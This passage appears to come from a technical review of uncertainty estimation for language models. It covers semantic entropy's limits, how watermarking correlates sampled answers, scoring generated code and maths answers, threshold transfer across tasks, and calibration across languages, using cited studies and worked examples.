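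Such errors are fairly common. Kuhn and colleagues checked 300 answers by hand and found the grouping 92.7% accurate on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA. McCabe and colleagues compared their own grouping program with human labels on a harder set of questions, most of which have several correct answers. When a person judged that all the answers to a question meant the same thing, the program still separated about 11% of the pairs of answers. Splitting 100 such answers into groups of 94 and 6 would separate about the same share of pairs, and would give a semantic entropy of 0.33 bits instead of zero.

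### Agreement without knowledge

Even a perfect estimate of semantic entropy would miss errors that a model repeats every time. If a model has learned a common misconception, all ten answers may repeat it, and the entropy is then zero, as it would be for a well-known fact. Farquhar and colleagues say that the method does not cover such cases.

This puts a ceiling on how well any entropy-based score can do. Suppose a share a of the wrong answers have zero entropy. No correct answer can score below them, so at best they tie, and a tie counts as half. The AUC can then be at most

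1 − a/2

If 40% of the model's errors are consistent across samples, the ceiling is 0.8, even with unlimited samples and perfect grouping. Instruction tuning usually lowers entropy, which may make consistent errors more common, but none of these comparisons measures how common they are.

*Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) derives semantic entropy from the standard theory of uncertainty in classifiers. In that theory, semantic entropy is a form of aleatoric uncertainty, which is randomness in the outcome, rather than epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge. Low semantic entropy means only that the model's answers are predictable. In *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models*, Abbasli, Toyoda and colleagues (2025) likewise warn that sampling gives overconfident results when a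 model's probabilities don't match how often it is right.

When Toney-Wails and Wails asked GPT-4.1 to roll a six-sided die, it answered "4" every time. The entropy of its answer was about 0.28 bits, compared with 2.58 bits for a fair die. This low entropy does not mean that the model knew how the die would land.

High entropy can also be misleading. The prompt "Name a continent" has seven correct answers, so a model that picks one at random has 2.8 bits of semantic entropy even though its answers are always correct.

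### When a watermark makes the answers repeat

These calculations assume that the samples are independent. Keyed sampling can break this assumption, because repeating a prompt with a fixed key also repeats the pseudorandom numbers. The Gumbel sampler then gives the same answer every time, so the estimated semantic entropy is zero for every question, even when the model is uncertain. Taking more samples or using the model's probabilities in place of counts doesn't help, because there is still only one group.

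Other watermarks make the answers correlated but not identical. Suppose a question has two possible one-token answers, and the model gives each a probability of 0.5. Two independent samples differ half the time. The table shows how often two samples would differ if they shared a key and preceding tokens, averaged over keys.

| Sampler | Chance that two answers differ |
|---|---|
| No watermark | 50% |
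| textGrain, in the simplified example of 70% and 30% | 42% |
| Green list, half green, bias 2 | 35% |
| SynthID-Text's tournament, 30 layers | At most 10% |
| Gumbel sampler | 0% |

The figure for the tournament follows from its effect on a choice between two tokens. If two draws differ with average probability d before a layer, they differ with probability at most d − d²/4 after it. Two equally likely tokens give d = 0.5, which 30 layers reduce to at most about 0.10. Ten answers would then often all agree even though the model gives both options equal probability.

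The watermark affects short answers the most. Once two long answers diverge, their preceding tokens differ, so the watermark uses different numbers for each and the later token choices become independent again. In an answer of one or two words, the first token usually determines the meaning, and the watermark uses the same numbers to choose that token in every sample.

These are calculations from the published designs, and none of the comparisons above tested semantic entropy on watermarked text. Outsiders don't have the providers' production settings, so they cannot work out how strongly repeated answers from Gemini or Claude are correlated.

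Some of the schemes described earlier avoid the problem. SynthID-Text keeps repeated answers independent if it stores its seeds across responses. A short answer may end before the undetectable watermark of Christ and colleagues starts. But TextSeal's two keys restore only part of the variety among answers.

A provider that estimates uncertainty itself can draw the extra samples without a watermark and mark only the answer that the user sees. Users who sample a watermarked model from outside can't do this. They could ask for a stated probability instead, since that method can work with a single answer.

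## Uncertainty estimates across tasks and languages

To estimate a model's uncertainty from sampled answers, a program must first identify which answers agree. Checking for entailment works well for prose but badly for code, and mathematical answers can be compared more simply. The comparison may also be less accurate in languages other than English, so a higher uncertainty score doesn't always mean that the model is less certain.

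### When two answers agree

In mathematics, a program can convert forms such as 1/2 and 0.5 to the same number, then treat two solutions as the same if their final answers are equal. This ignores the reasoning, which contains most of the entropy. A solution of 400 tokens at 0.3 bits each has a text entropy of 120 bits, but if every sampled solution gives the answer 12, the entropy of the final answer is zero.

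Two programs agree if they behave the same way, however different their text is. Suppose a user asks for a function that adds up the prices above a limit, and the model writes three versions:

```python
def total_a(prices, limit):
    total = 0
    for p in prices:
        if p > limit:
            total += p
    return total

def total_b(prices, limit):
    return sum(p for p in prices if p > limit)

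def total_c(prices, limit):
    return sum(p for p in prices if p >= limit)
```

Versions A and B look different but always return the same total. Version C differs from B only in its name and one token, `>=` instead of `>`, which makes it wrong. For prices of 5, 10 and 20 and a limit of 10, A and B return 20, while C returns 30.

If ten samples contain four copies of A, three of B and three of C, the entropy depends on how the program groups them:

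| Rule for grouping | Group sizes | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text | 4, 3, 3 | 1.57 bits |
| Identical behaviour | 7, 3 | 0.88 bits |
| Identical results on tests where no price equals the limit | 10 | 0 bits |

*Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) runs programs on the same inputs and groups those whose results all match, including the type of any error. It also accounts for how far apart the groups are. *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (2026) also groups programs by their outputs, and notes that exact equivalence is generally undecidable, meaning no procedure can determine it for every pair of programs. Tests can therefore prove that two programs differ, but matching results don't prove that they are equivalent.

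Sharma and David (2025) used symbolic execution in *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation*. This method runs a program on symbols instead of particular numbers and records the conditions for each path through the code. In the example, symbolic execution could find that B and C differ exactly when a price equals the limit, even if no test includes that case.

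### Scores for generated code

A language model can also judge whether two programs would give the same outputs for all valid inputs. In *Functional Entropy*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) tested this on 1,055 Python, 386 Java and 270 SQL problems. For each problem, five OpenAI and Google models from 2024 and 2025 each wrote one program by greedy decoding and ten more at temperature 1. Gemini 2.5 Flash grouped the programs it judged equivalent, and functional entropy is the entropy of these groups. The table gives the AUC for detecting wrong programs, averaged over the five models.

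| Score | Python | Java | SQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional entropy | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| Number of functional groups | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| Similarity of the programs' text and structure | 0.78 | 0.67 | – |
| Entropy of the most uncertain token | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Average token entropy | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Probability of "true" when the model judges its program | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
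| Confidence stated in words | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.64 |

Ordinary semantic entropy, with an entailment model trained on prose, barely distinguished correct programs from incorrect ones. Its AUC was between 0.47 and 0.58 in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and language, and 0.74 in the other. The entailment model put nearly all the programs into one group, so correct and incorrect programs both had an entropy near zero. As with open questions, counting the groups worked as well as computing their entropy.

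The example above suggests why the most uncertain token is a better guide than the average. If the model gives `>` a probability of 0.7 and `>=` a probability of 0.3, that token has 0.88 bits of entropy, which adds only 0.015 bits to the average in a 57-token program. However, the most uncertain token may be a harmless variable name, and token-level scores are not enough to tell it from a mistake.

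When Gemini grouped programs by behaviour, more than 93% of the programs in a typical group did behave alike. But it wrongly separated between 10% and 18% of the Python programs, and perhaps as many as 45% of the SQL queries, from others with the same behaviour. Bouchard and colleagues found that these separations inflated the entropy without reducing the AUC. They still recommend running good tests where these exist.

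The uncertainty estimates performed worst on Java, which Bouchard and colleagues attribute to the language's rigid boilerplate. The test problems may also be part of the cause. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 91% of the Python problems and GPT-4o-mini solved 51%, but on the Java problems Gemini solved 53% and GPT-4o-mini 56%. Since the much stronger model did no better on Java, many of the failures may come from unclear instructions or faulty tests, and a model can fail such problems even when it writes ten identical programs.

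### Mathematics and open questions

Ou and colleagues tested their scores on school mathematics (GSM8K) and Python problems (HumanEval) as well as TriviaQA. Each cell in the table gives the AUC, then the calibration error, for Qwen3 4B, again without reasoning. The calibration error is the average gap between a bin's confidence and its share of correct answers, where each bin holds answers with similar confidence.

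| Score | TriviaQA | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the complete answer | 0.85 / 0.22 | 0.61 / 0.49 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.75 / 0.51 | 0.51 / 0.84 | 0.47 / 0.39 |
| Stated probability | 0.73 / 0.20 | 0.59 / 0.40 | 0.66 / 0.18 |
| Probability of "true" | 0.86 / 0.53 | 0.64 / 0.45 | 0.64 / 0.40 |

Ou and colleagues found that semantic entropy did no better than chance on either mathematics or code. Their code result agrees with that of Bouchard and colleagues, since both teams grouped answers with an entailment model.

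On GSM8K, only about 4% of the answers were right, and a calibration error of 0.84 implies an average confidence of almost 90%. Either the model kept repeating the same wrong numbers, or the entailment model grouped different numbers together. Comparing the numbers directly would show which happened. A second model, Llama 3.2 3B, had a similar drop, from an AUC of 0.81 on TriviaQA to 0.60 on GSM8K.

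The self-reported scores look better on GSM8K, but they seem to come from a different set of answers. The accuracy figures published with the probability of "true" are possible only if at least 12% of the answers were correct. The prompts may have improved the answers as well as the confidence estimates.

### One threshold for several tasks

To act on a score, a user has to choose a threshold above which to reject an answer. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, tested whether thresholds set on one dataset work on another. They set thresholds on 500 questions from one dataset to catch a target share of the wrong answers, then measured the share of wrong answers that the same thresholds caught on 1,000 TriviaQA questions. The table gives the difference between the target share and the measured share, averaged over all targets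 from 0 to 100%. Each cell gives the result for Llama 3 8B, then GPT-4o-mini.

| Score | Set on TriviaQA | Set on NaturalQA | Set on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.035 / 0.060 | 0.065 / 0.029 | 0.073 / 0.045 |
| Text entropy, length-normalised | 0.032 / 0.072 | 0.103 / 0.048 | 0.101 / 0.066 |
| Probability of "true" | 0.035 / 0.123 | 0.087 / 0.163 | 0.255 / 0.200 |
| Stated confidence | 0.172 / 0.084 | 0.182 / 0.131 | 0.280 / 0.142 |

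Semantic entropy was one of three scores, out of 19, whose error never exceeded 0.10. With a threshold set on mathematics, a user of Llama 3 who wanted to catch 80% of the wrong answers to TriviaQA questions would typically catch between 73% and 87%. Self-reported scores transferred badly, with errors of up to 0.28.

This measure ignores false alarms, so a score can have a low error without being useful. A random score between 0 and 1 would transfer almost perfectly, because any threshold would flag about the same share of wrong answers in every dataset.

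Even if a threshold catches the same share of errors on every task, the share of flagged answers that are wrong depends on how often the model is wrong. Suppose a threshold flags 80% of wrong programs and 20% of correct ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro was wrong on 9% of the Python problems, so only 28% of the flagged programs would be wrong. It was wrong on 55% of the SQL problems, so 83% of the flagged queries would be wrong.

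Bakman and colleagues found that telling the model to answer confidently made many uncertainty scores less accurate, especially the probability-based ones for GPT-4o-mini. Typing errors and earlier chat messages mostly had little effect. The researchers did not test transfer to code. A threshold from open questions would hardly work for code with entailment-based entropy, because that entropy is close to zero for almost every program.

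### Confidence in other languages

Across languages, too, a score can rank answers well without accurately estimating the chance that they are right. In *Shared Doubt*, Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov (2026) trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to predict whether answers to French questions were correct, then applied it to translations of the same questions without further training. The table compares the probe with other scores for Qwen3 8B on MKQA, a set of short factual questions. Each cell gives the AUC, then the calibration error.

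| Score | Spanish | Russian | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on French | 0.82 / 0.20 | 0.80 / 0.16 | 0.64 / 0.16 |
| Answer probability, length-normalised | 0.81 / 0.61 | 0.79 / 0.62 | 0.81 / 0.56 |
| Stated confidence | 0.75 / 0.59 | 0.72 / 0.61 | 0.67 / 0.72 |
| Probability of "true" | 0.30 / 0.19 | 0.43 / 0.12 | 0.60 / 0.13 |

The French probe ranked answers almost as well in Spanish and Russian as probes trained on those languages. In Japanese it reached only 0.64, while a probe trained on Japanese reached 0.87. The Japanese activations therefore contained information about correctness that the French probe did not capture. Across all language pairs, ranking transferred best between related languages with the same script, and calibration transferred best between languages in which the model was about equally accurate.

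A low calibration error can be misleading. The probability of "true" has some of the lowest errors in the table, but these errors nearly equal the share of correct answers, which was 18% in Spanish, 13% in Russian and 12% in Japanese. A score that rated every answer near zero would have the same errors but wouldn't help identify the correct answers.

The token probabilities ranked answers about equally well in all three languages but were far too high in each. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) also found that language affects ranking less than it affects accuracy. For a Mistral model on multiple-choice questions, accuracy was 34% in languages with a lot of training data and 15% in those with little. Between the two groups, the AUC fell only slightly, from 0.66 to 0.62, while the calibration error rose from 0.30 to 0.39. Guessing among four options would give an accuracy of 25%, so many of the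 answers in the second group were probably unusable for other reasons.

*Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) found that instruction tuning made models more overconfident in languages with little training data, even when the tuning did not include those languages and the answers had not improved. Models' stated confidence varies only slightly by language. In *Zero-shot Large Language Models for Automatic Readability Assessment* (2026), models rated how hard texts were to read, and their average confidence was 0.81 for English and 0.77 for other languages. Their confidence stayed high even on Greek textbooks, where the ratings were poor.

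### Semantic entropy on the same questions in five languages

*Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues, 2026) tested semantic entropy on translated questions. Four instruction-tuned Llama and Mistral models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, answered about 7,400 questions in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. The questions were about a region's capital, a place's country or an official language.

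Each cell in the table gives the drop in accuracy compared with English, followed by the change in semantic entropy's AUC, both in percentage points. The figures are calculated from the published averages and ratios of the two changes, which do not show whether the AUC rose or fell.

| Questions | German | Hindi | Bengali | Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | 13 / 7 | 45 / 12 | 49 / 10 | 51 / 12 |
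| Countries | 27 / 9 | 44 / 7 | 50 / 7 | 51 / 7 |
| Official languages | 7 / 2 | 40 / 1 | 50 / 2 | 43 / 1 |

The models lost more than half of their accuracy in several cases, but semantic entropy's ability to distinguish right from wrong answers changed much less. The averages in the last row are smaller than some of the changes for individual models. For Urdu, the AUC of individual models changed by 3 to 14 points, but the average change was only 1 point, so the AUC must have risen for some models and fallen for others.

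Probes did better than semantic entropy in every language, but they had the advantage of training on labelled answers. They also transferred badly. A probe trained only on English capitals lost 22% of its AUC in German and 35% in Urdu, compared with 8% and 14% after training on all five languages. The probe used only the model's last layer. Kyriakou and colleagues' probe transferred better, perhaps because it combined all layers, of which they found the middle ones mattered most.

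Sampling can also help locate errors within an answer. *keepitsimple at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025), an entry in a language-technology competition, used the entropy of sampled answers to mark words that were probably wrong. It ranked highly in Basque, Italian and Hindi, but also marked correct words when the samples were noisy.

### Four reasons for a gap between languages

The simplest explanation for higher entropy is that the model knows less in that language. For Mistral 24B on the capitals task, average next-token entropy rose from 0.325 in English to 1.762 in Urdu (no unit given), while accuracy fell from 80% to 29%. One would expect this if the model were unsure which name to choose.

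Variation in wording could also have contributed, even in answers of one or two words. Foreign place names often have several spellings in Hindi or Urdu, and a model that alternates between them has higher text entropy even if its uncertainty about the place is no greater. Such variation can also cause correct answers to be marked wrong, because Datta and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it contained the reference answer's exact spelling. In a manual check, this rule matched human judgments for more than 95% of the English answers, but for only about 88% or more of the answers in other languages.

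A third possible cause is weaker grouping. An entailment model might miss paraphrases in Urdu, or merge different answers as it did with code. Datta and colleagues instead used LaBSE, a multilingual model that converts each answer into a list of numbers, and grouped answers whose numbers were similar enough. So their results don't show how well entailment works in these languages.

The tokenizer also affects how uncertainty estimates compare across languages. Datta and colleagues found lower accuracy in languages whose text needs more tokens per byte, but those languages also tend to have less training data. The tokenizer's effect on length-normalised scores is easier to calculate. If a model gives an answer a probability of 0.25, the average probability per token (the geometric mean) is 0.5 when the answer has two tokens and 0.84 when it has eight. The answer is equally probable in both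 cases, but a threshold of 0.7 would reject the two-token version and accept the eight-token one.

Higher fertility (more tokens per word) normally lowers entropy per token, so it can't explain the rise in Urdu. Datta and colleagues suggest that the model had to choose among more tokens, and less familiar ones. Unfamiliar tokens could raise entropy, but the direct cause would again be a lack of training rather than the higher fertility.

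### Isolating the choice of wording

If languages differ only in how many ways the same thing can be said, text entropy should differ between them while semantic entropy and the error rate stay the same. The table shows three invented cases in which the model chooses between one right and one wrong answer, each with several equally likely wordings.

| Language | Chance of the right answer | Wordings per answer | Text entropy | Semantic entropy |
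|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 2 | 1.47 bits | 0.47 bits |
| B, with more wordings | 90% | 8 | 3.47 bits | 0.47 bits |
| C, with less knowledge | 50% | 2 | 2.00 bits | 1.00 bit |

Judged by text entropy, the model seems least certain in language B, although it is wrong five times as often in language C. If freedom of wording added the same two bits of entropy to every question in B, the AUC within B would not change, because the answers would stay in the same order. Only a threshold set on language A would fail when applied to B. Freedom of wording harms the ranking within a language when it varies from one question to the next.

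None of these studies tests the prediction. In Datta and colleagues' data, entropy and error rose together, so the effects of wording and knowledge cannot be separated.

A proper test would measure both entropies for whole answers to the same questions in two languages, using one model, the same sampling settings and no watermark. It would have to discard answers in the wrong language, since Datta and colleagues found that models often reply in English unless told not to. Native speakers would group the answers by meaning and mark them right or wrong, because an automatic judge could bias the result. GPT-4.1, which marked the answers for Kyriakou and colleagues, agreed with people less well in Japanese than in the other languages, mostly because it rejected correct answers.

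A model's knowledge is the hardest factor to hold fixed between languages. Supplying a passage that contains the answer would help but might not be enough. *From tests to effect sizes* (Sälevä, Ataman and Lignos, 2025) tested four models on XQuAD, which has the same passages and questions in several languages. The standard deviation of scores between languages was still 5 to 12 points out of 100, while resampling the answers and questions within a language gave an average standard deviation of 0.7 to 1.5 points. Researchers comparing entropy between two languages would therefore also need to select questions that the model answers correctly equally often in both, using one set of samples to select the questions and a fresh set to measure entropy.
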